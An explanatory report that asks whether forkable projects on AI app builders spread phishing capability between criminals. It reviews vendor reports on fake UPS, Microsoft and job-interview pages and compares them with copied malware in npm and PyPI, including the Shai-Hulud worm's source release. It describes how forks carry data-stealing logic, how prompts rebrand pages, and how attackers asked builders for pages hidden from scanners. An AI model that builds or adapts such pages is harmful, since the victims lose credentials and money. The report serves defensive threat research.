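# How openly forkable AI-generated projects spread harmful capability between users

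## What is a forkable AI-generated project, and what does a copy carry with it?

An AI app builder is an online service that turns a written request into a working website or program and usually hosts the result. Three popular ones are Lovable, Replit and v0, which comes from the web-hosting company Vercel. Another is DeepSite, from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and small demonstration apps. *Hackers used Hugging Face’s AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on criminals' use of DeepSite.

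All four let one user copy and change what another has made. Someone opening a café can start from a stranger's menu page, and a fraudster can do the same with a stranger's fake bank page. *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, an August 2025 report by the email security company Proofpoint, mentions this possibility after the company found fake delivery and login pages on Lovable. Whether one malicious project becomes the source of many attacks depends on what a copy contains and who makes it.

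### From a request to a live site

On Lovable, a user describes an app in a text box, and the builder writes the code and shows a first version in a preview. The user then asks for changes in a chat, and the preview updates as the builder makes them. Lovable defines a project as everything that belongs to one app: the chat, the preview, the source code, a history of every version, and the settings. At this stage, outsiders can't open any of it unless the maker shares it. Publishing puts the app at a live web address, where anyone with the link can visit it unless the maker restricts access. Visitors don't see later edits until the maker publishes again.

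The project is the editable source, and the published app is the live site that visitors see. According to Lovable's *Control project access*, the two have separate access settings, and neither affects the other. A maker can keep the project private while anyone can visit the app, or let strangers copy a project that has never been published. This matters for an attack because victims need only the published app, while a second fraudster wants the project. A fake login page may rob thousands of people even if nobody else can fork it.

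Closing the project doesn't stop a visitor from saving what the browser displays. Proofpoint notes that people have always been able to clone a site's HTML and CSS, the code for its text and appearance. But such a copy lacks whatever runs on the server, such as the code that stores what people type.

Other builders handle visibility differently. According to Replit's *Project Visibility*, only invited people can see a project, while the published version can be open to anyone with its address. In v0, the main setting applies to the chat in which the user builds the app. According to v0's *Sharing*, chats are private by default but can be shared with a team, anyone who has the link, or the public, including search engines. Anyone who can view a chat sees its entire history, so they get both the app and the requests that produced it.

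Hugging Face comes closest to using a single setting to control both who can open an app and who can copy it. It hosts small apps, including DeepSite's pages, in Spaces, and its *Spaces Overview* describes three levels of visibility. In a public Space, anyone can run the app, read its source and clone it. A protected Space keeps the source private while the app stays open to visitors, but only paying customers can choose that level. In a private Space, visitors can see neither the app nor its source. A free account therefore can't keep the source of an open app private, so if a victim can reach a fraudulent page on a free Space, anyone else can copy it.

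A project's default visibility is the setting it has if its maker changes nothing. Platforms can change this default. Lovable made free projects public by default until November 2025, and outsiders can now fork one only if its maker has turned on a setting called public remixing.

### What a fork copies and what it leaves behind

A fork is an independent copy of a project that its new owner can edit. Lovable and Replit call it a remix, and v0 and Hugging Face call it a duplicate. This report uses "fork" for all of them.

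To let others copy a Lovable project, its maker turns on public remixing and shares the project's link. Anyone who opens the link sees a preview of the latest version, including unpublished changes. After logging in, they can press a button, name the copy (the default is "Remix of" followed by the original's name) and get a new project in their own workspace. They gain no access to the original, and later changes to either project don't carry over to the other. If the maker later turns public remixing off, existing copies stay with the people who made them.

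A copy of a Lovable project includes the app's code, and with it the app's layout and look. It also includes the structure of the database tables and the functions that run on the server, which Lovable sets up again for the copy. If the original used secrets (passwords and keys stored apart from the code), the new owner gets their names but not their values. Lovable does not copy the stored data, the custom web address, the collaborators or the links to outside services. It copies the chat only if the person copying could already edit the original. The copy starts unpublished.

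A second fraudster who forks a fake payment page gets the page, the form and the logic that handles what people type. The fork does not include the card numbers the first fraudster collected or the web address victims were visiting. The second fraudster also has to reach their own victims. The fake UPS delivery page that Proofpoint found on Lovable, for example, was distributed in nearly 3,500 messages.

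If the address or key of an outside service is written in the code rather than stored with the project's secrets, a copy keeps sending requests to that service, which its new owner may not expect. Lovable advises people to have the builder look for such addresses before they use a copy. Otherwise, an innocent user may send data to a stranger, and an investigator who finds two pages sending data to the same address may misread the connection between them.

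The new owner changes the copy the same way the first owner made it, by asking the AI. According to Replit's *Remix an app*, its AI starts from a working app instead of a blank slate. A request can change the wording, language, colours or brand, as well as where a form sends its contents. Proofpoint observed that anyone could use a chat prompt to give the fake UPS page another company's branding and have it report to a different account on Telegram, the messaging service. Someone who can't read code can therefore get a working fraud and adapt it.

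Services differ in how much a fork reveals about its origin. Replit shows a "Remixed from" link on each fork and displays the original's build prompt on its cover page. It copies all files and lets the new owner roll back to the original's earlier checkpoints, but it doesn't copy the conversation behind them. The fork starts with a fresh database unless the original's data is available to copy. Hugging Face copies a Space's public configuration values but not its secrets. Copies start out private on both services.

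These forks differ from the older kind on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to GitHub's *Forks*, a fork there stays connected to the original, displaying the original's name beneath its own and sharing its visibility. A fork of a public repository (a project's store of code) is therefore public, and its owner can't make it private. This makes copying far easier for outsiders to count on GitHub than on a builder, where forks start out private. A copy made from a GitHub template is less closely connected to the original. GitHub's *Creating a repository from a template* describes a copy with the same files and folders but a new history that begins with a single entry. A plain re-upload, in which someone downloads the files and posts them as a new project, has the weakest connection.

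| Kind of copy | What comes along | What stays behind | Tie to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable remix | Code, empty database structure, names of secrets | Data, secret values, web address, collaborators | Suggested name "Remix of…" |
| Replit remix | All files, earlier checkpoints, names of secrets | Web address, chat, usually data | "Remixed from" link |
| GitHub fork | Files and full history of changes | Members, issues, settings | Original's name on display; shared network |
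| GitHub template copy | Files and folders | History of changes | Separate history |
| Plain re-upload | Whatever files the copier has | Everything else | None |

### Four routes from one project to many harms

Phishing is the attempt to get passwords, card numbers or other sensitive data by posing as someone trustworthy, through what NIST, the US standards institute, calls "a fraudulent solicitation in email or on a web site". A phishing kit is a ready-made set of files for a fake login or payment page, which criminals sell, share and reuse. An operator is the person or group running an attack.

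A campaign is an organised run of attacks that share a lure, target group or infrastructure. MITRE's *Campaigns*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, similarly defines one as activity over a period of time with common targets and objectives. An operator can run many campaigns, alone or with others.

Package registries are public libraries from which developers install other people's code, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Researchers have counted copied malware much more thoroughly in these registries than on AI builders.

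Suppose a fraudster builds a fake page for paying town library fines that keeps the card numbers people enter. A stranger finds the project, forks it, asks the AI builder to make it look like a swimming pool's payment page instead, and sends the link to his own list of targets. He has reused a malicious project that he perhaps could not have built himself.

The first fraudster might instead make forty forks of her own, one for each town in the county. A security company would count forty pages, which would look as closely related as the library and swimming pool pages. But there would still be only one operator, and nobody would have learned or gained anything new.

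A teacher might fork a free quiz app without knowing that its maker wrote the code to send every pupil's name to a fixed address. Copying the app has spread harm to the teacher and the class, but the ability to cause that harm remains with the maker. Malware in package registries commonly works this way, with developers installing components that look useful but contain malicious code.

In the last case, a harmless project becomes harmful after someone forks it. For example, someone might copy an honest bakery's online order form, change the business name and take deposits for cakes they will never make. Proofpoint also raised this possibility, noting that a user could remix even a legitimate site on a free Lovable account and weaponise it with a prompt.

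Only the swimming pool and false bakery cases pass capability from one user to another, and the swimming pool case passes more. The man with the swimming pool receives a finished fraud, including the parts that capture card details, while the false baker receives a good-looking form and has to add the deception himself, much as he would with any template. All four cases can produce many similar pages, so you can't tell them apart by counting pages.

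### When does a crowd of copies amount to seeding?

To show that one project led to several campaigns, an investigator has to establish that the campaigns all drew on it and that different operators ran them, both of which are harder than they sound.

Resemblance between two projects is poor evidence that they came from the same original project. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) tested Lovable, v0 and Replit with the same request three times each in May 2026, and Lovable generated its projects from its own starter template. Two strangers using Lovable can therefore end up with a good deal of code in common without seeing each other's work. Fake Microsoft pages also resemble one another because they all imitate Microsoft. Proofpoint traced several campaigns in which a Lovable page did little more than show visitors a puzzle and send them to a counterfeit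 Microsoft login run on Tycoon, a phishing service for hire. Two such campaigns may have Tycoon in common but no Lovable project.

Better evidence comes from a platform's own record of which project a fork came from, or from oddities that no template or brand would explain. In *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026), investigators found the same peculiar email address in a hidden form field across similar-looking fake university pages. Many of the pages also sent their contents to a script with the same unusual name. These shared details strongly suggest a common origin, but they don't identify who ran the pages, since criminals share and sell templates. The investigators searched GitHub and underground forums for a public kit with those oddities and found none, but could not rule out that one was circulating privately.

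Telling operators apart is harder, because the place where a page sends stolen data is an obvious clue but an unreliable one. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found 20 email addresses that were each used by more than one phishing kit. One person may own the kits that share an address, or a second person may have copied a kit and left the first person's address in the code. Forking a project likewise copies any address written into it. Different destinations don't prove that the operators are different either. The same study extracted 292 Telegram bot tokens (keys to automated accounts that can receive the stolen data) from 314 of the 732 live kits it collected, and noted that a new Telegram identity costs almost nothing to create, so one operator can have dozens.

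The builder can see which account forked which project and when, although one person can open several accounts. Outsiders can usually see only that a project was open to copying, which doesn't show that anyone copied it. For example, any Lovable user could have started a new campaign from the fake UPS page, but Proofpoint described one campaign and identified no second operator.

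## What abuse of copyable AI-built projects has been documented?

Security companies have published at least ten accounts of criminals using AI app builders since early 2025. Most describe and count fake pages. Few discuss whether a stranger could have copied the project behind a page. Of those that do, Proofpoint's account of a fake UPS site on Lovable is the most detailed.

### The fake UPS page

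The operator sent nearly 3,500 emails in June 2025 through Zoho Forms, a legitimate service for making online forms. Each email contained a link or an attached web page with a link. Some links went straight to the fake UPS site, and others went to a second Lovable app that forwarded visitors there. Proofpoint first saw both apps on 15 June.

The site had forms for personal information and card details, and it collected the codes banks text to customers to confirm payments. It posted everything to a Telegram channel. The project behind it had "harvester" in its name, which suggests its maker wasn't very worried about who might see it.

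Any Lovable user could fork this project, though the operator hadn't necessarily chosen that. In mid-2025, a free Lovable account included up to five requests a day, free hosting and an "Edit with Lovable" badge on every site. Other users could build on a free account's projects as often as they liked. Only paying customers could remove the badge or make a project private, so an operator with a free account had to leave the fraud open to copying.

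A fork would have copied the whole fraud, including the step for the text-message code, so a second fraudster would have needed only to change the branding and the Telegram account.

Proofpoint showed that this was possible, and Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it. Proofpoint did not say whether anyone had forked the project by then, or how many times.

The operator probably published the original project, because the site's address matched the project's name, and a Lovable fork now gets a name beginning "Remix of" unless its owner types another. However, Proofpoint called the project a template and wrote that the site was "based on" it, which could mean that the operator had started from someone else's work. Proofpoint's evidence doesn't settle whether this was a case of one operator using another's project.

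Lovable matched Proofpoint's findings with a cluster of phishing sites that its own Trust and Safety team had already found. That same week, it took down one cluster with hundreds of domains. The related sites could have come from repeated forks of one project, one person making the same request many times, or a group sharing a set of instructions. Proofpoint doesn't explain in its account what linked them.

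### Campaigns that used Lovable as a doorway

Proofpoint's other campaigns on Lovable were mostly bigger, but a fork of their pages would have been worth much less.

The largest campaign, in February 2025, involved hundreds of thousands of emails about shared files and affected over 5,000 organisations. As in other campaigns, a Lovable puzzle page led to Tycoon's fake Microsoft login. The puzzle was a sum, a version of the CAPTCHA tests that sites use to keep out automated visitors. A similar campaign in June sent emails about employee benefits that posed as messages from the targeted organisations' human resources departments. Proofpoint also saw Lovable puzzle pages that led to fake bank sites.

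In another June campaign, of nearly 10,000 messages, a Lovable page imitated Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service. It sent visitors to a site outside Lovable that was probably meant to empty their cryptocurrency wallets. At the end of July, Proofpoint found a German-language campaign in which a Lovable page posed as a secure invoice download page. The download came from the file-sharing service Dropbox and installed zgRAT, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

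Proofpoint showed that these campaigns used free hosting at a respectable-looking address, but it didn't show that any of them used a copied project. Some of the pages may well have been open to forking, since every project on a free account was, but Proofpoint didn't publish which kind of account made each one.

Even if the projects were open to forking, a copy of the February page would have given a newcomer only an arithmetic problem and a link. The newcomer would still have had to pay for Tycoon, which stole the passwords, or find a substitute. The UPS campaign was dozens of times smaller, but its project would have been far more useful to copy because the theft happened inside it. The number of victims is therefore a poor guide to how much harmful capability a project could pass on.

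The invoice campaign is the most suggestive of reuse. Proofpoint later saw English-language campaigns that used the same techniques against different organisations. A builder can easily translate a page, so the English pages could have been forks of the German one, but they could also have been new. Proofpoint didn't report whether the same operator was behind both.

In 2025, the security company Trend Micro found 52 fake CAPTCHA pages used as doorways on Vercel's addresses, 43 on Lovable's and 3 on Netlify's, another web-hosting company. The emails leading to them had subjects such as a required password reset or a change of postal address. Activity rose sharply from February to April, fell, and rose again in August.

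Vercel's lead over Lovable, which Trend Micro highlighted, isn't a comparison of AI builders, because Vercel hosts hand-written sites as well as sites made with v0, and the address doesn't distinguish them. Trend Micro suggested that attackers may know Vercel and Netlify better because those services are older. It attributed the abuse to easy set-up, free hosting and trusted addresses, and reported no forks. At least one Lovable page appears in both Trend Micro's and Proofpoint's lists of examples, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

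KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a later Lovable case in which several pages imitated the login page of one government-related agency. The attackers put them on newly registered domains with names close to the real one, but forgot to replace Lovable's logo as the browser tab icon. The icon is good evidence that the attackers used Lovable, but it doesn't show that one page was copied from another, because unrelated users who never changed that setting would have the same icon.

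### Projects that strangers could open

In April 2025, two months before the UPS campaign, Netcraft found publicly visible malicious projects on a builder called Same. Netcraft is a security company that tracks phishing sites and gets them taken down. Netcraft's *Same* explains that a user supplies a website's address or a screenshot, and the builder copies the site's appearance and some of its behaviour, then puts the copy online for free.

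New projects on Same were public by default and appeared briefly on its homepage, so Netcraft was able to read the users' requests and the AI's answers. Anyone who could see the chat could also get the site's files.

One user had the AI tool Same copy the login page of Roblox, a gaming platform, and then asked it to make the page send login details to a server on the chat service Discord. Same refused the second request, but the copied page was already online. The user then asked for the files in an easily editable form, and later copied several sites that offer cheating software for Roblox. A second user copied the login page that the communications company Wildix uses for BambooHR, a payroll and personnel service. BambooHR has noted that criminals can use stolen administrator accounts to divert people's wages.

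Anyone who found the Roblox project could have taken its files, but they would have got a convincing login page without the part that steals the password. The BambooHR copy also had the wrong logo. Netcraft did not report anyone reusing either project, and there was little reason to, because the next person could have Same copy Roblox's real login page instead.

Hunter Schwartz of Aikido Security searched for abuse of DeepSite and found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face Spaces. They imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft and PayPal, and Schwartz traced 29 of the pages to DeepSite. *Reputation Radar #22* (2026), a weekly report from the security-data company Reput.io, adds that some of the attackers asked the builder for pages that search engines and automated scanners wouldn't see, and in some cases told it how the form should handle a victim's password. The password instructions suggest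 that at least some of these projects, like the fake UPS page, stole victims' data themselves rather than only sending victims to another page that did.

Aikido reported the pages on 16 October 2026, and all were paused or offline by 29 October.

If one of these pages was on a free Hugging Face account, its owner couldn't keep it open to victims without also letting others copy it. The number of the 42 pages on free accounts isn't public, but someone who expected to lose the page would have had little reason to pay for an account.

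No one has reported a fork among the 42 pages. The pages covered 28 brands, so some brands must have had more than one page, and a search for forks would start with those. But pages for the same brand could be unrelated, since several unconnected criminals might all want Microsoft passwords. A fork could also be under a different brand, since changing the brand is the main reason to make one. And a second operator's copy would have stayed private until its owner opened it to victims.

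### v0, and copies of the builder itself

Bordjiba and De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, described fake sign-in pages that attackers had made with v0 to imitate several brands. One brand was a customer of Okta, the login-management company where both authors work. The attackers hosted the copied logos on Vercel's servers along with the pages, which can make a fake site look more legitimate. Okta's researchers were able to make similar pages themselves, and they found other phishing sites on Vercel that imitated Microsoft 365 and cryptocurrency companies. Vercel restricted access to the pages that Okta identified.

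Bordjiba and De la Hoz reported that public GitHub repositories offer clones of the v0 application itself and guides to building similar tools. They argued that this puts advanced phishing within reach of more people. They gave no count of the phishing pages and did not mention any forks of them.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because someone who copies v0 gets an empty text box and still has to ask for the fake login page and find victims. The copy would free them from Vercel's rules and from the risk of losing a Vercel account, which is a real advantage to a criminal who keeps getting banned. But the program is harmless in itself, plenty of honest developers want their own version, and Okta gave no example of an attacker using one.

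*Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) describes a set of v0 pages that look much more closely related. Cofense, the email security company where DeHarty works, had seen a series of fake job interviews at Nike, Adidas, Ferrari, Louis Vuitton and other well-known companies. Victims typically get a page that looks like a calendar invitation, followed by a fake Facebook or Google login. The attackers made both with v0. In one Adidas version, they had connected the page to Telegram to collect what people typed.

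The result would look like this if one operator had built the Nike version and others had forked it. DeHarty's simpler explanation is that v0 makes it quick to produce another page, either for a new brand or to replace one that a host has removed. The Cofense account doesn't rule out forks, but a stranger would normally have needed the link to fork a private v0 chat. One operator or group is therefore more likely than several strangers copying each other.

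### Why bigger counts don't help

Some companies have published far larger numbers. Proofpoint has flagged tens of thousands of Lovable links in email each month since February 2025. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) reported that the consumer security company Gen Digital had blocked about 140,000 malicious AI-generated sites from January to the end of August 2025, or roughly 580 new ones a day. The report looked at 40 builders and found that nearly half of the sites were ordinary phishing pages that imitated well-known logins, while about a quarter involved cryptocurrency.

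Abuse also seems to be growing fast. In Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* (2026), Luke Wood, who manages its partnerships with internet companies, gave figures for two platforms. One rose from fewer than 250 abuse reports a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 that October. The other rose from about 10 attacks a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026.

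These figures are good evidence that criminals favor AI builders, but they provide almost no information about forking, because a copied site and a newly generated one each add one to the total. Gen Digital's numbers work out to fewer than one and a half protected customers per blocked site, which suggests many pages that each reached few people, and both methods can produce such pages.

The totals may also include sites made without AI. Gen Digital's examples include sites on Webflow and Squarespace, where people were building pages by hand long before AI could do it. Wood said that telling whether a site was made with AI is "not an exact science", especially once it has its own domain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that website generators made up about 40 per cent of the AI services that criminals misused for phishing, but this doesn't measure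 how much phishing involves a builder. The two real pages that Unit 42 described from May 2025 offered a free coupon and gift cards, and again linked to password-stealing sites elsewhere.

Wood said that some of the builders Netcraft examined have a simple option to clone a page, which a fraudster could use to launch more attacks based on it. Wood was describing what the builders allow fraudsters to do with their own pages, and Netcraft didn't report seeing an attack that used the option.

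A single page can also do a lot of damage without being copied. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* covers a case from July 2026 that the security company Huntress found. The attackers disguised a public Artifact, a document or small program that Anthropic's chatbot Claude makes and hosts, as the download page for Claude's desktop app. They bought advertisements on the search engine Bing to bring people to the page, which drew more than 7,000 views. Malware infected at least 29 organisations in two days.

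### Which routes have investigators seen?

The table sorts the cases by the four ways one project can lead to many harms. "Observed" means an investigator identified a fork. "Possible" means the project was open, or very probably open, to the people who would have had to copy it, but nobody reported that they did. "Unknown" means the published evidence doesn't show whether the pages were open or how they were related.

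| Route | Observed | Possible, not observed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second operator forks a malicious project | None | Fake UPS project on Lovable; login pages on Same; DeepSite pages on free accounts | Lovable doorway pages; v0 sign-in and job-interview pages |
| One operator forks their own project many times | None | Fake UPS project; DeepSite pages | Lovable cluster with hundreds of domains; German and English invoice pages; government-agency pages; job-interview pages |
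| An innocent user forks a project that secretly harms them | None | No reported candidate | No reported candidate |
| Someone forks a harmless project and makes it harmful | None | Legitimate free projects on Lovable in mid-2025; clones of v0 on GitHub | Whether any of the fake pages began this way |

The Claude Artifact isn't in the table because it was a single page, and the large totals aren't there because nobody can sort them.

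An empty "Observed" column is limited evidence against forking, because email security companies see messages and the addresses in them, and none of these accounts includes a builder's own count of forks for a malicious project. A fork with new branding, a new address and a new Telegram account would look like any other fake page to Proofpoint or Trend Micro.

Still, the column would probably not be empty if strangers were copying each other's projects all the time. Forks tend to carry over oddities, like the strange email address that investigators found across the fake German university pages. Companies that look at thousands of fake pages should occasionally notice these, even without a builder's help. The cases so far are consistent with forking between operators being rare, but also with it being fairly common and nobody having looked for it.

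## How much malware in npm and PyPI is copied from earlier malware?

Researchers have looked for copied malware in package registries for years, and most of the malicious packages they can examine share code with other malicious packages. It is much harder to establish how often one criminal took that code from another.

Package registries such as npm and PyPI are a fair comparison for public projects on AI builders, because anyone can download a package and copy its code for as long as it stays up. As with the fake UPS page, someone copying a malicious package has little to change.

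Attackers also have good reasons to copy their own work. Many rely on typosquatting, which means publishing a package under a misspelling of a popular one so that developers who mistype the name install it. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) found typosquatting in 61 per cent of the packages they studied for *Backstabber's Knife Collection*. Each misspelling catches different people, so uploading the same code under many names can catch more of them. Registries also don't let attackers reuse the name of a removed package, so they need a new name to continue after a removal.

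### How researchers find the copies

To measure copying, researchers need the malicious packages' code. Security companies publish the packages' names, but the registries delete the packages, so researchers look for surviving copies in archives and on mirrors (servers that keep their own copy of a registry). Ohm and colleagues had 469 names and recovered code for 174 of them. They found 64 per cent of the PyPI packages but only 29 per cent of the npm ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, collected more than 23,000 names and couldn't get the code for over 60 per cent.

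Zhou and colleagues suggest that registries removed many of the lost packages before the mirrors had copied them. This could skew the results, because crude copies of known malware are easy to catch quickly, so the missing packages may include more copies than the surviving ones.

A computer can spot identical packages by calculating a short fingerprint from each, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Ohm and colleagues judged similarity by hand, while Zhou and colleagues automated the comparison. They turned each package's code into a tree that represents its structure, then used an OpenAI model to turn the tree into a list of about 3,000 numbers, so that similar programs got similar lists. They then used K-means, a standard sorting method, to group packages with similar lists, starting with three groups and adding more until the groups settled.

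K-means puts every package into a group, even a package that doesn't closely resemble any other. The average group size therefore depends partly on when the sorting stops. Zhou and colleagues checked groups by hand for false matches, but they acknowledged that nobody has a set of packages with known origins to test the method on.

Finally, researchers compare upload dates within each group, to see whether the packages appeared minutes or months apart.

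### What the studies counted

Ohm and colleagues placed 157 of their 174 packages, or 90 per cent, in 21 clusters. Half the clusters had three packages or fewer, and the largest had 36. Packages in the same cluster appeared 42 days apart on average, but the median was under eight days.

Two packages could be put in the same cluster because they shared similar malicious code, or because one depended on the other, so that installing the first automatically installed the second. The 90 per cent figure includes both kinds of link. A dependency isn't a copy, but including dependencies probably doesn't inflate the figure much. Zhou and colleagues counted them separately and found only 28 packages linked by dependency, against thousands linked by similar code.

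In that larger collection, the roughly 4,900 PyPI packages fell into just 36 groups of similar code, an average of about 137 packages per group. The npm groups averaged about 18 packages.

In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023) removed the repeats from a later, bigger version of Ohm's collection because they wanted to train a detector on one example of each kind of malware. They kept the latest version of each package, one package from each known campaign, and one from any set that scored the same on all 141 of their measures, such as the number of lines of code and how scrambled the text looked. The 2,071 npm samples shrank to 102, and the 273 PyPI samples shrank to 92. For npm, the last step alone cut 1,408 samples to 102. Matching on every measure is a good sign of shared code, though some very small packages could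 match by accident.

Malware appears more repetitive on PyPI than on npm in Zhou's figures, but the reverse is true in Ladisa's. The difference may come from which packages each team collected, because one flood of uploads can outnumber years of ordinary malware. Zhou and colleagues describe a flood of 5,943 malicious packages on PyPI, more than all the PyPI packages in their own groups. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes a smaller flood in March 2024, when nearly 200 typosquatting packages appeared on PyPI in a day.

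Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, gathered 4,669 pieces of malicious code from PyPI, GitHub, the programming forum Stack Overflow and other places, and found little similarity between PyPI malware and malware from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues compared malicious packages with each other, so both results can be right if attackers on PyPI mostly reuse PyPI malware and rarely borrow from GitHub. The GitHub samples averaged 23 files and the PyPI samples two, so the GitHub code would have been awkward to turn into a small package.

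Guo and colleagues found an exception in PyPI packages whose code closely matched the output of Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to simulate attacks. People with no connection to each other can produce similar code with Metasploit, as they can with Lovable's starter template.

More recent datasets are larger or more detailed, but they don't settle how much copying there is. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 npm packages. They removed only 262 duplicates from an initial 9,551 versions, probably because they were looking for repeated entries and not for shared code. They also found that npm malware became so much simpler between 2021 and 2023 that some detectors couldn't tell it from harmless packages. This makes similarity weaker evidence of copying, since two people who independently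 write a very short program to steal a password may write nearly the same one.

*PyFEX* (2026) shows the opposite error, an undercount of copies. Its PyPI collection contained 2,961 distinct samples after the removal of copies and of 112 harmless packages included by mistake. The matching tool still treated some copies as different programs when their hidden contents differed slightly, so the true number of distinct samples is probably lower. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 370 PyPI packages, but for recurring sequences of behaviour rather than copied code.

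Most malicious packages in both registries are probably closely related to other malicious packages. None of these researchers counted how many people were behind the packages.

### One busy operator or many copiers?

Ohm's 90 per cent is the share of packages that belong to clusters, and it doesn't show how often code passed from one person to another. If one operator made each cluster, 21 people uploaded all 157 packages and no code passed between them. If a different person uploaded every package, code passed between people 136 times, once for each package apart from the 21 originals.

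The dates rule out much of the second possibility. The largest cluster, formed around a package called crossenv, has 36 packages. Eleven appeared within 15 minutes on 19 July 2017, and the other 25 within half an hour on 1 August. Two dozen strangers are very unlikely to have found the same malware and republished it in the same half-hour. At most, the code changed hands once, between the two bursts. This reduces the maximum number of handovers from 136 to 102, and any other clusters published in bursts would reduce it further.

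The longest gap was 353 days, between two PyPI packages in one cluster. The second package contained no malicious code of its own. It only pulled in the first, which was still available and undetected. Although a stranger could have found the first package in that time, the most likely explanation is that its operator came back and published the second to get more people to install it.

Zhou and colleagues found that 80 per cent of their similar-code groups were active for only a few days, which again fits one person uploading quickly. But they assumed, and didn't test, that a single actor or group was behind each set of similar packages, so their 137 packages per group can't be evidence that code spread between people. Guo's 2023 study has clearer examples of operators reworking their own code, with 18 packages whose malicious code changed from one version to the next. In one package, that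 code shrank from 26 lines to 17 but did the same job.

Timing alone can't show whether a stranger or the original maker reused a package, since a stranger could copy it within an hour and its maker could return to it after a year. The name on an upload is also weak evidence because anyone can invent one, and Ryan and colleagues flagged a suspicious author identity 222 times in their 370 packages.

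Encryption keys are more useful for telling whether two packages have the same operator. Some malware encrypts stolen data with a public key, so that only someone with the matching private key can read it. If two packages use the same public key, whoever holds the private key can read what both of them steal, and a stranger who copied the package without changing the key could not. A shared public key therefore points strongly to one operator or to partners. Different public keys, like different Telegram accounts, are much weaker evidence of separate operators.

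It also helps to know when outsiders could first get the malware's source code, because a new variant built before then probably came from someone in the original group, while a later one could have come from anyone. Researchers rarely know this date, but for one family of npm malware they know the exact day.

### Shai-Hulud before its code was public

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals the developer's passwords and access keys and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintains. SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge* reports that the worm infected hundreds of npm packages and probably thousands of developers in two waves, in September and November 2025. The monitoring company Datadog counted 796 packages in the November wave, which together had more than 20 million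 weekly downloads, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

In a study like Ohm's, those 796 packages would form a cluster 22 times the size of the largest one in Ohm's study. The cluster would not show that anyone else had adopted the worm, because the worm copied itself.

Unit 42 tracked two more waves in April 2026, starting on the 22nd and the 29th. The second, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, hit four packages for developers who use SAP's business software. Unit 42 connected the waves partly because both disguised text with the same custom method. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the wider campaign. On 11 May, TeamPCP attacked again, and by the end of the day Unit 42 had documented infected versions of 169 npm packages, some with genuine signed build records.

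The home-made disguise was good evidence of a common operator in April, when few people outside the group could have had the code behind it, but it stopped being so on 12 May.

### What happened after the release

On that day, what appeared to be the worm's complete source code turned up on GitHub, under several accounts that TeamPCP had probably hijacked. It came with instructions for users to add their own keys and servers. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that GitHub soon removed the code, but other accounts had already forked it.

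Datadog's researchers had saved a copy of the published code and found in it 19 of the 22 techniques that earlier investigators had linked to TeamPCP. The code is therefore almost certainly the group's own. But those 22 techniques came from attacks in 2026, so the match doesn't prove that TeamPCP also ran the 2025 waves, or that the published code is the version used in them.

TeamPCP wanted people to use its worm. SecurityWeek reports that the group and BreachForums, a criminal forum, announced a contest with cash rewards for attacks on the software supply chain. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) describes another motive suggested by OX Security, which sells software-security tools. If many people use the worm, it becomes harder to attribute any one attack to TeamPCP.

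OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* gave only thin evidence for the company's almost immediate announcement that independent attackers were modifying the code. One GitHub account had proposed a change that would let the worm run on another operating system, and OX named two more accounts with possible links to the code. OX said it was too early to tell whether the three accounts belonged to TeamPCP members or outsiders. One reason to suspect that the first belonged to an insider was that its owner shared the group's fondness for cats.

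A better case came within days. OX Security's *New Actors Deploy Shai-Hulud Clones* describes four malicious packages from one npm account, most with names that imitated popular packages. One contained an almost unchanged copy of the published worm, with a new server and key. The other three contained different malware, including a program that made the victim's computer take part in attacks on websites.

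OX argues that this wasn't TeamPCP mainly because the code wasn't disguised at all, whereas TeamPCP had always disguised its own. The new server and key are weaker evidence, since the instructions told everyone to change them and TeamPCP could have done so too. The odd mixture of programs and the reliance on misspelled names also seem unlike TeamPCP, which had been breaking into real projects. A newcomer trying out free code is a much simpler explanation than TeamPCP staging a clumsy attack to confuse investigators, so this is probably a case of malware passing from one operator to another.

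Later attacks are harder to place.

| Date in 2026 | Attack | npm packages | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Wave that began with TanStack, a set of web-development tools | 169 | TeamPCP, according to Unit 42 |
| 12 May | *Source code published* | | TeamPCP |
| Days later | Misspelled packages | 4, one containing the worm | Probably an outsider, according to OX Security |
| 19 May | Wave that hit antv, a set of chart-drawing tools | 323 | TeamPCP, according to Unit 42 |
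| 1 June | Miasma | At least 32 | Uncertain |
| August | ChainDrop | Over 1,300 | Uncertain |
| September | Return of an old Shai-Hulud program | 4 releases | Uncertain |

Unit 42 attributes the antv wave to TeamPCP, even though the wave came a week after the release. Unit 42 also warns investigators not to blame TeamPCP for an attack only because it uses this worm. By that standard, the antv attribution needs evidence other than the code, and it is less secure than the attribution of the 11 May wave.

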